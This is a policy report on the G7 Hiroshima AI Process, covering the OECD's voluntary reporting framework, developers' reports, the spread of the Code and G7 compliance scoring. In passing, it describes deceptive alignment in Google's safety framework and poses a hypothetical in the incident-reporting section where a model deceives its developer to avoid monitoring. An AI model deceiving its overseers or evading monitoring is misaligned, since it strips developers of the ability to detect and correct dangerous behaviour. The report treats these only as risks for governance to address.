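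The framework is meant to work through public disclosure. A company that describes its risk management may notice gaps in it. Other developers can read the report and copy good practices, business customers can use it to choose a supplier, and governments can see what the industry already does before they write rules. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares the framework with the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose frameworks gradually became common reference points. The comparison is a little generous, because a developer can ignore the questionnaire and still sell its models, while a network that ignores internet standards has trouble exchanging traffic with other networks.

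### What the OECD found in the first reports

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. The sample included four leading American model developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Japanese technology and telecommunications companies, and some much smaller advisory, research and educational organisations. The OECD read the submissions and described the organisations' practices under the questionnaire's seven headings. It calls the results preliminary in the abstract.

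Developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society and used more advanced methods to evaluate them, while smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sectors. Many respondents used red-teaming or had AI tools test other AI systems. A few were looking into the security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, all of the first 19 organisations described several layers of safeguards, such as secure testing environments, changes to the model and monitoring after release.

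Practice was less developed in other areas. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large companies used technical markers such as watermarks, often in pilots. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly gave the information to clients in contracts. Organisations often worked with universities and governments on these questions, and less often with civil society groups.

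These findings are useful as a description of what organisations that volunteered chose to write about themselves. In its press release, the OECD (2025) went further and wrote that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports cannot establish that, because the OECD did not test any systems and had no earlier round with which to compare the answers. Organisations with weak practices also had little reason to volunteer.

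There is somewhat better evidence that the exercise affected the companies that took part. Several told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, according to its *G7 AI transparency reporting*. This evidence is also self-reported, but the effect is modest and plausible, and it does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

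The G7's influence is hard to separate from other influences. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that organisations emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governing AI. A company may therefore report under the Hiroshima code something that it does because of the EU's AI Act and would do without the code.

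### Three companies, one question

The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies risks, including the "unreasonable risks" that the code leaves undefined. A company can use its answer to explain which risks it considers unreasonable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave very different answers in April 2025.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a taxonomy of risks to safety, privacy and security, along with the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which is built around "Critical Capability Levels". One set of these levels concerns misuse by people, and the other concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Google also says it runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to be low enough to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level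 before the next round of tests.

According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company must have sufficient safeguards before it can deploy a model with a "High" capability score, or further develop one with a "Critical" score. OpenAI also sorts risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable, and lists eight areas to which it pays particular attention, including bias and help with cyberattacks.

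Most of Anthropic's answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are single sentences that direct readers to its Transparency Hub, a part of the company's website. One, for example, refers them to the Hub's "Risk Identification" section. The answers total 10 pages, compared with 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, according to Bogen and colleagues. Anthropic was not necessarily less open than the others, since the Hub links to its safety policy and to long technical documents about its models. But a company can change its website at any time, so someone who follows the link in 2026 may not find what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025. A record of changes over time is one of the main things an annual report could provide.

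None of the three answers would settle a disagreement between two developers over whether to release a model that breaks into 40 of 100 test programs. In its answer, OpenAI says that a "High" score brings safeguards, but not which result counts as "High" or which of its models have reached it, and Google says that a critical level exists, but not where it is set. Both companies have published more detail elsewhere, but the questionnaire did not require them to bring it together in a form that would let a customer compare one company's limit with another's.

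The answers on incidents are even vaguer. All three companies replied "yes" when the OECD asked if they used incident reports to help identify risks. OpenAI replied that it tells others about incidents "when appropriate", through direct contact with customers and partners, legally required disclosures, and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. It weighs transparency against security and confidentiality each time. Anthropic referred again to its Hub, and mentioned an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Google cited the same agreement. These answers do not describe or count any incidents, or define how serious an incident must be before the company makes it public.

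A year later, outsiders still lacked this information. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a review of 13 model providers by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. The review found that people knew more than ever about how customers use the models and about the models' possible effects on jobs, but still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

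### Can outsiders compare or check the reports?

The fullest independent assessment so far comes from Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework and people who worked for developers or civil society groups. They support the framework and want it to continue, which makes their criticisms more telling.

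One problem is that the reports cover different things. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers (organisations that use AI systems), and the rest as both. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Several organisations marked many questions as not applicable, and about a third relied heavily on links to other documents. A bank choosing between two suppliers could easily end up comparing one's corporate ethics committee with the other's test procedure for a single model.

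The answers are also hard to verify. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or experimental ones. The organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely included error rates or benchmark results. On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining, for instance, how they hide personal details in training data. The assessment partly attributes this to the wording of the questions, since asking whether a company does something invites a short assurance.

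Bogen and colleagues suggest that the frontier developers with the most staff and public attention may give less detailed answers and instead "curate transparency" through documents that they publish and control themselves. Anthropic's report fits this description, and OpenAI's and Google's fit it in part.

The OECD accepted some of the criticism in its summary of the first round. It conceded that the broad definition of advanced AI sometimes limited comparison between reports, and passed on participants' requests for clearer guidance, structured answers and a shared glossary. It was much less receptive to ranking the reports. Participants had objected strongly that rankings could "penalise honesty" and discourage others from joining, and the OECD agreed that the reports should count as good-faith contributions.

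The objection has some force, because a careless ranking would place a company that writes only that it has excellent filters above one that admits its filters fail in a tenth of cases. But this is a danger mainly because nobody checks the answers. If an independent auditor reviewed both reports, the first company would have to produce a figure too. Without any comparison, customers cannot favour the more careful company, although their choices are one of the main ways publication is supposed to improve behaviour. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with stronger practices then have less reason to take part, because outsiders cannot see the difference, while weaker ones may resist any format that would expose them.

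The assessment's proposals are fairly cautious. It recommends that companies state which parts of a report have been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditor found. It also suggests some quantitative measures and a set of minimum expectations, such as explaining who has the authority to stop a high-risk project and how independent the safety team is from the product team. A company could meet all of these without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The assessment does not call for the OECD to inspect companies in the way that the Financial Action Task Force sends examiners to its members.

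It is also unclear who reads the reports. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Among respondents who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group, so awareness among ordinary business customers may well be lower. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD decide which audience each report is for, because an engineer and a purchasing manager need different things from it.

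### Version 2.0

The OECD answered many of these complaints on 28 May 2026, when it launched a revised questionnaire in Paris alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Organisations from seven countries had tested it. Some of the companies that report also helped write the questions. Microsoft, for example, says it contributed through an informal task force led by the OECD, according to IT Brief Australia.

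The main change is that respondents no longer all face the same questions. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on what applies to its role. A hospital software firm that builds on another company's model should no longer have to explain how somebody else collected the training data. The format is also simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized enterprises, which had struggled to find the staff time to answer 39 open questions. The OECD also added agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and linked the form to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so respondents can refer to a tool instead of describing it.

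This should make reports by similar organisations easier to compare, and the OECD wrote in its press release that participants now provide "comparable information". But the changes mostly make reporting less tiresome for companies, and do not address complaints that the reports are hard to trust. The OECD's published list of changes includes no outside audit or new check on accuracy, and the OECD still states on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them.

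The revision also moved the framework further from its original subject. The OECD described the changes as extending it "beyond large model developers", and the new reporters include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may help similar organisations that are adopting AI, but they have little to do with the dangers that developers should test for under the code.

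### Who has reported, and who has not

Published participation figures vary, mostly because people counted on different days. The OECD gives a publication date for each report, so readers can reconcile the figures.

| Date | Version | Reports so far | Latest additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2025 | 1 | 17 | Google, KDDI |
| 23 April 2025 | 1 | 19 | Fujitsu, Rakuten |
| 28 May 2025 | 1 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
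| 29 December 2025 | 1 | 25 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA, Infosys |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.0 | 31 | All published on one day |
| 19 November 2026 | 2.0 | 35 | Odysai, Cognisant, SUHUL, By My Side Labs |

The best count of reporters in the first round is 19, the number in the OECD's announcement. A count made just before Fujitsu and Rakuten joined the list would give 17. The total for version 1 is 25, the figure CAIDP gives for 4 May 2026. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page wrongly implies that the September 2025 analysis covered all 25, although five of those reports did not exist yet.

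Version 2.0 had drawn 35 reports by the end of November 2026, 16 from the 25 organisations in the first round and 19 from newcomers. The nine organisations that had not reported again included Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. All nine had gone more than a year without a new report, which is a ground for delisting under the OECD's rules. Ten of the newcomers were French, whereas no French organisation had taken part in the first round, so France's presidency and its promotion of the new version probably explain much of the increase. No organisation from Italy, whose presidency commissioned the questionnaire, has reported in either round. Nor has any from the United Kingdom, although at least one British organisation took part in the pilot.

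More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, were among those that had not. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but published a report.

The 13 companies and institutes in Partnership on AI's review give a rough idea of how well the framework covers the makers of general-purpose models. Six have reported at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven have never reported: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. Elon Musk's company xAI, which is not in the review, has not reported either.

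DeepSeek and Alibaba appear to be ineligible to take part, at least through their Chinese headquarters, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and has not adhered to the OECD's recommendation. Meta, xAI and IBM do not face this obstacle. Meta had also made the White House commitments of July 2023, so it could have answered many of the questions from work it had already promised to do.

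Knowing about the framework does not seem to be enough to make an organisation report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the first version had submitted a report when Bogen and colleagues counted. They suggest that governments which support the Hiroshima process, and large corporate customers, could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or award funding. At present, a developer that does not report avoids the work and the risk that somebody will hold its answers against it, and gives up little more than a place on the OECD's website.

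## How far has the Hiroshima code spread?

Many more governments have endorsed the Hiroshima code than companies have reported under it. By August 2026, 69 countries and the European Union had joined the Friends Group, which Japan set up for governments that support the Hiroshima process. Endorsing the code is easier than writing it into rules, and changing conduct because of it is harder still. The clearest trace of the code in law is in the EU's AI Act, which describes the dangers of advanced models in almost the same words. The EU and California now legally require developers to report serious incidents, but their rules settle questions that the G7 left open, such as what counts as an incident and how soon a company must report it.

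### Who supports the Code

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Friends Group in May 2024 alongside an OECD ministerial meeting. He said its members, already more than 49 countries and regions, would work with Japan to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process, whose members exchange information. This official description is looser, because a government can support the spirit of the process without applying any particular part of the Principles or the Code.

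The ministry's member list from May 2025 contains 55 countries and the EU. Of the countries, 31 belonged to the G7 or the EU and so had helped write the Code, directly or through the EU. Thirty-seven belonged to the OECD, whose AI Principles partly overlap with the Code. Most early members therefore had little new to accept. *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for an expert panel, lists the Philippines, Senegal and Peru among the later members.

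Companies and other organisations can join a parallel body, the Partners' Community, which began in February 2025 with 16 members, according to CAIDP, which is itself a partner. Partners are meant to help governments understand and implement the process and to encourage developers to answer the OECD's questionnaire. Both bodies have grown steadily. The October 2025 figures come from *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The latest figures come from *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), an article by 春夏冬 in the Japanese online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

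| Date | Friends Group (countries and EU) | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August (Friends) and October (Partners) 2026 | 70 | 52 |

Attendance is probably a better sign of interest than membership. Of the group's 66 members in March 2026, 34 attended its meeting in Tokyo that month, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan was the only G7 country among the nine countries that took part at ministerial level. Attendance was higher among the partners, at 32 of 38.

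Members do not have to choose between rival groups either. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia took part in Tokyo at ministerial level. Four months later, they became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, along with China and Russia (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). They may well want training and technology from both sides. Their support for the Hiroshima process is weak evidence that they prefer the G7's rules to China's.

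### The Action Plan of March 2026

At the Tokyo meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan for the following year. The plan consists of projects on AI governance and on helping people use AI, which members and partners volunteered to run. Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand are the only governments that lead any of the projects. The British foreign ministry co-hosts a workshop with Thailand. Companies, international organisations and non-profits lead most of the rest.

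Some of the projects are new and specific enough for an outsider to check. Thailand and the OECD planned to test a toolkit for applying the OECD's principles with officials from Southeast Asia. The World Bank and Japan offered AI courses for member countries. SaferAI, a European non-profit, promised a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modelling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI. It was the only project in the plan explicitly on that subject.

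Other entries describe what organisations were already doing. Anthropic listed its Transparency Hub, its research on how people use AI, its safety policy and its reports under the Code. Autodesk, which makes design software, cited more than 40 "transparency cards" it had published about AI features in its products. The Japanese telecommunications company KDDI listed a website it had already built. The United Nations Development Programme gave a target of $1 trillion in economic growth by 2035, but even if that growth occurred, it would be hard to attribute to the Hiroshima process.

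The project most relevant to the Code's spread is a study of its interoperability with other governance frameworks. Japan and Singapore lead it with Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that has also reported under the Code. The two countries also plan to compare the Code, point by point, with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide to AI governance. Such a comparison can show a company that applies the Code which parts of the ASEAN guide it already follows, but it adds no obligations.

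No project in the plan commits a government to putting the Code into law. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7's digital ministers nevertheless welcomed the plan and the group's growth among developing countries. The leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Evian a few weeks later.

### Traces in law and policy

Similar wording alone does not show that the Code influenced a later rule, because governments were drafting many similar lists in 2023. A rule that names the Code or repeats wording that first appeared in it would be better evidence.

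The EU's AI Act comes closest to the second kind. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Its text matches action 1 of the Code almost word for word. Both include models that copy themselves or train other models, systems that interfere with critical infrastructure, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have separately arrived at a phrase as odd as "an entire domain activity".

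The American companies' commitments of July 2023 cannot fully explain the match between the Code and the AI Act's recital either. The G7 took its warning about self-copying models from those commitments, but it added the warnings about critical infrastructure and a chain reaction, and both appear in the recital. EU negotiators agreed on the Act's main terms in December 2023, after the G7 had published the Code. The recital also attributes its list to "international approaches", but does not name the G7.

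The Code is therefore the likely source. However, the EU helped negotiate the Code, so EU officials may have written some of these phrases themselves and then reused them in EU law. A recital creates no duty of its own, but it guides how the articles are interpreted, so the list matters when a company or the Commission has to decide which risks the law covers.

The link to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is weaker. Independent experts drafted its chapter on safety and security over nine months, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office should take "international approaches" into account in such codes, which could include the Hiroshima process. But the opening recitals of the *Safety & Security Chapter* never mention Hiroshima, though they refer repeatedly to the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting wrote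 that their chapter could be "a starting point for global standards", so they evidently did not think the G7 had already provided one.

Japan has made the most direct use of the Code. In the *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024, two ministries name the Code and tell developers of advanced systems to follow it. The guidelines, like the Code, are voluntary. Japan's 2025 AI law directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms but does not specify which norms. Officials do connect the law to the Hiroshima process. The ministry's briefing of February 2026 covers the process alongside the law and the government's plan for carrying it out, and the Japanese AI Safety Institute's list of activities, *活動(International)*, includes an August 2025 event on the process's "Alignment with the Japan AI Act". Japan proposed a non-binding framework in the first place, so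 its guidelines are evidence of consistency more than of a change of mind.

Canada launched its voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, a month before the Hiroshima Code was finished, so it cannot have copied the final text. But Canada was also taking part in the G7 talks, so the two drafts could have influenced each other. The evidence from the United Nations is no stronger. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, using the same three adjectives as the G7. The White House had already used them in the title of the companies' commitments, so they could have come from there. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also do not bind governments.

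### Reporting an incident under three texts

Rules on the same subject can differ widely, as those on incident reporting do. The table compares the Hiroshima Code with the EU code of practice and California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier models. The law's terms are from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

| | Hiroshima Code | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
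|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | No definition | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control that cause death or injury; some deception of the developer by a model |
| Who receives the report | Other developers, researchers, the public and "relevant public authorities, as appropriate" | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
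| Deadline | None | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Follow-up | None specified | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that | The developer may amend its report |

All three texts provide for reports from outsiders and protect trade secrets. The EU code covers in more detail the incident records and channels for outside reports in action 2 of the G7's Code, and California's law sets up a channel for reports from the public. The G7's Code is broader in one respect, because it asks developers to share information with the public and with one another. California's law exempts the reports from the state's public records act and gives the public only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

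The differences matter as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the theft. In California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the developer would not have to report it yet. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer should share information on security risks "as appropriate", which it could take to mean waiting until its own investigation is over.

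A model might deceive its developer to avoid monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and make a catastrophe materially more likely. If the developer notices before any damage occurs, it has 15 days to report the incident in California. The EU deadlines do not apply, because none of the harms that trigger them has happened. The Hiroshima Code covers the case in principle, since it lists "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" among the things to share, but it again sets no deadline and names no particular recipient.

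Signing the EU code is also voluntary, but the obligations behind it are legally binding. The code's safety chapter concerns the few companies that have obligations under Article 55 of the AI Act, which include reporting serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers include requesting information, getting access to a model and having it recalled. In California, the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

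Both laws also use the amount of computing in training to determine which developers are covered. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. Such thresholds go out of date. The experts who led the EU drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, but warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or let companies contest the presumption. A regulator can make such changes more easily than an annual summit can.

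### Did the Code lead, or were others already heading there?

Most of the similarity between the Code and later rules could come from shared sources. The Code drew on the commitments that companies made in July 2023 and, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, on policies that G7 members already had. A government whose later law resembles the Code may be continuing the policy it brought to the negotiations.

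In California's SB 53, the legislature explains its reasons at length, crediting a state working group on frontier models and the safety frameworks that major developers had already adopted, but not the G7. The law requires developers to explain how they incorporate "international standards" but does not specify which, so a company could cite the Hiroshima code or ignore it.

Hisayuki Fujii, Japan's communications minister, told the other G7 ministers in October 2026 that the process serves as a common base for AI governance, 春夏冬 reported. This is a more modest claim than that other countries' laws came from it. On this view, governments will keep their different laws, but a company should be able to organise its testing, records and disclosures once and use them everywhere. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* reports a similar argument from a discussion in New Delhi in February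 2026, where participants considered how voluntary reporting could help governments learn faster and bring their approaches closer together where safety and rights most require it.

Japan also has an interest in this argument. 春夏冬 points out that if the G7 builds on existing work, Japan can bring a framework it already runs, whereas a new institution would reopen the contest over design and leadership. That interest does not make the argument wrong, since a company that has documented its tests for the OECD questionnaire can probably reuse some of the work in Brussels or Sacramento.

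A sceptic would reply that a common base must add to what its users had already agreed. Most of the early Friends belonged to the OECD, and the companies had already made most of the Code's promises to the White House. A text as general as the Code can also be compatible with everyone's rules without making those rules more alike. CAIDP, although it belongs to the Partners' Community, asked the leaders in June 2025 to go further and ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty.

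The sceptic has the better case on incident reporting, because a company cannot use the Code to work out what it must tell either authority, or when. California's law shows how interoperability could work in practice. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal requirements are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and meets the federal standard then complies with the state law too. The Hiroshima Code could not qualify, because it is not a federal document and has no reporting requirement precise enough to be equivalent. Japan and Singapore's comparisons could be a first step towards common definitions, but somebody would still have to write those definitions into the Code or the laws.

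Evidence that the Code changed what companies do is harder to find than endorsements or matching wording. From May 2025 to March 2026, the Friends Group grew by ten members, while the number of published reports rose only from 20 to 25. 春夏冬 likewise says of later growth that a larger group does not by itself lead to reporting. Some partners have not filed reports. IBM, for example, had joined the Partners' Community by February 2026 but had filed no report by the end of November.

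The companies that do report often describe practices that did not originate with the Code. Anthropic's main contribution under the Action Plan is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023, a month before the Code. Other companies cited EU legislation in their first reports. In 2025 California's legislature made reporting by developers mandatory, giving as its reason that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. There would be stronger evidence of the Code's influence if a developer began to test models or disclose incidents where no law required it, and gave the Code as its reason. So far companies say the main benefits of reporting have been clearer responsibilities and better internal communication.

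## Do G7 governments keep their promises on AI?

G7 governments have kept most of the AI promises that researchers have checked, but researchers have checked only a few, and most of those were easy to keep. Kirton puts the members' average compliance score at 92 percent for AI, against 78 percent across all subjects and summits. The AI average comes from four promises out of about 105, and none of the four required a government to test, inspect or restrict an AI system.

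### How the scoring works

The scores come from the G7 Research Group in Toronto, which has published compliance reports every year since 1996. The volunteers who do the work, many of them students, first select about 20 of the promises that the leaders made at a summit. According to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a collection of essays published before the 2026 summit, they chose 20 of about 150 promises from Kananaskis in 2025. They took more from the host's priorities and from subjects on which the leaders had promised a lot, so the sample was not random.

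The analysts then use official documents and press reports to find out what each member did before the next summit, counting the European Union as an eighth member. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. The group averages the eight scores, adds one and divides by two to get a percentage.

Suppose four members score +1 and four score 0. The average is 4 ÷ 8, or +0.5, and (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 is 0.75, so the published score is 75 percent. Half the governments did everything they promised and the other half did some of it, so the score does not mean that governments did three quarters of what they promised. Six members at +1 and two at −1 also produce 75 percent, although two governments would then have failed to keep their promises. If all eight did only part of what they promised, the score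 would still be 50 percent.

Politicians quote these figures. In 2015 Chancellor Angela Merkel cited a compliance rate of about 80 percent, and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) reprints her remark at the front.

The analysts write separate rules on what counts towards each promise. The 2025 rules are fairly strict. To get full marks on a promise about skills for the quantum technology sector, for example, a member needed at least three "strong" actions, such as passing a law or funding a national programme. A conference that led to nothing new counted as "weak". But the analysts were generous in judging which actions were relevant. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave Canada full marks, and the first actions they list are C$656,053 for a project to help women with episodic disabilities at work and C$26.1 million for general youth employment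 projects.

### What the AI scores cover

The table compares each AI score with the average for all promises the group assessed in its main report on the same summit. The overall averages for 2018, 2019 and 2021 come from *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal, 2022), and the 2023 average comes from *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024). Kirton's average does not include the Kananaskis scores, from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, because they are newer.

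| Summit | Promise from the leaders' AI commitments | Score | Summit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% | 83% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share research | 100% | 79% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners before a GPAI meeting | 94% | 90% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima AI process | 100% | 96% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI for small firms | 88% | 80% |
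| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | 80% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Work with poorer countries on digital divides | 94% | 80% |

Much of AI's lead comes from comparing recent promises with old ones. The 78 percent average covers every summit the group has scored, and recent summits have mostly scored higher. The four summits in Kirton's AI average scored 87 percent overall, which reduces the lead from 14 points to five. With so few promises, a five-point lead could easily be chance. At Kananaskis alone, scores for single promises ranged from 31 to 100 percent, so a set of four could average anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

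The larger set of digital promises did no better than average. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 332 promises on digital subjects, including AI and quantum technology. The group has assessed 22 of them and found average compliance of 74 percent. Scott's averages for individual members come to about 77 percent, so one of these figures may be slightly off, but neither is above 78 percent.

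Of Kirton's four promises, only the one from Biarritz was in the group's regular report on that summit. The other three scores come from separate assessments, some of which the group may have made long afterwards. According to a note in Kirton's list, the group assigned another Charlevoix promise on skills to an analyst in January 2025, more than five years after the period the 2018 report covered. Someone who picks a promise that late may already know roughly how it turned out. Separate assessments can also get less review. For example, the group's Paris office did not send stakeholders its special report on the 2018 summit (Emorine 2020, in *The G7 from Charlevoix to Biarritz*) before publishing it.

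#### Charlevoix: retraining

At Charlevoix, the leaders committed to promote "workforce development and reskilling programs", especially for women and people at risk of being left out. The commitment appears in their text on AI but does not mention AI, so a government could keep it with any sensible training policy.

A very similar promise from the same summit, to give all workers the skills and education for a changing labour market, scored 100 percent. The *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) credited Canada with C$2.8 million for labour market information in the trucking industry and more than C$1.7 billion over six years for workers in Alberta, including funding for apprenticeships and English lessons. These may be good policies, but they are weak evidence of how Canada governs AI. It is also odd that two such similar promises scored 25 points apart.

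#### Biarritz: exploring

At Biarritz, the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". They wanted to understand and share research results and best practices, and to bring international AI initiatives together. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) splits this promise into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share results, exploring ways to share best practices, and supporting the development of international best practices. Members received full marks if they acted on three of the four, and all eight members did.

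Canada's first listed action was founding GPAI with France on 26 August 2019, the last day of the summit and the day before the assessment period began. The second was an expert centre for GPAI in Montréal, with C$10 million from the federal government and C$5 million from Quebec. Canada had been planning an international panel of AI experts since 2018, so it would almost certainly have done this without the Biarritz promise. The United States also got full marks, even though it did not join GPAI until May 2020, about nine months into the period.

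#### Cornwall and Hiroshima: meetings and a process

At Cornwall, the leaders promised only to "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI. The score of 94 percent means that seven members got full marks and one got partial marks.

Of these promises, the one made at Hiroshima is the best evidence that G7 governments keep their promises on AI. The leaders gave ministers a specific task with a deadline, and the ministers completed it and also produced the code of conduct. But all eight members received full marks for the work of one working group, so their scores count as a single observation. The scores also do not depend on whether developers follow the code.

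#### Kananaskis: spending on adoption

Including the three Kananaskis promises brings the average score for AI promises to 91 percent over seven promises. Japan and the United States got partial marks on small firms, Japan and the United Kingdom on energy, and Germany on digital divides. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen had only public sources up to 1 June 2026, but the group invites corrections and says it can recalculate scores.

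A government can keep a promise to "sustain" investment by continuing what it already does. Canada, for example, lists C$174 million over three years for programmes that help businesses adopt and sell AI, according to ISED. *From commitments to coordination*, in G7 France: The Évian Summit, presents the EU's InvestAI initiative, which aims to raise €200 billion, as an example of progress since the Kananaskis summit. But the European Commission announced it in February 2025, four months before Kananaskis.

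The promises most relevant to frontier models have no compliance score. Kirton gives none for any of the AI promises made at the Apulia summit, including those on cooperation between national AI institutes and on compatible rules.

### Studies of summit compliance

Earlier researchers found much lower compliance. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored 209 promises from the first fifteen summits and concluded that the leaders had delivered about a third of what they promised. Energy promises scored comparatively well, while the few concrete promises on exchange rates had a strongly negative score.

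Some of the gap between a third and 78 percent comes from how the scores are expressed. The economists' average was +0.32 on a scale that, like Toronto's, ran from −1 to +1, and the Toronto formula would convert that to 66 percent. The economists also applied a harder test. They looked mainly at outcomes, which depend on luck as well as effort, while the Toronto analysts mostly look at what governments do. A government that pays for a training course can get full marks from the Toronto analysts even if nobody finds a job through it.

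Later studies found that compliance had improved. Kokotsis, who became the Research Group's director of accountability, reported a substantial increase over a later cycle of summits, with clear differences between countries and subjects. In 2006 Kirton found that compliance had risen over 31 years, including in the United States, but wrote that scholars could not convincingly explain why.

Drawing on nearly 6,000 assessments of individual members, Rapson and Kirton (2024) report in *AI for Global Governance* that members fully met only 62 percent of their G7 commitments. This is compatible with an average compliance score of 78 percent, because partial compliance earns half marks. If both figures described the same commitments, members would have fully met 62 percent of them, partly met 32 percent and failed to meet 6 percent.

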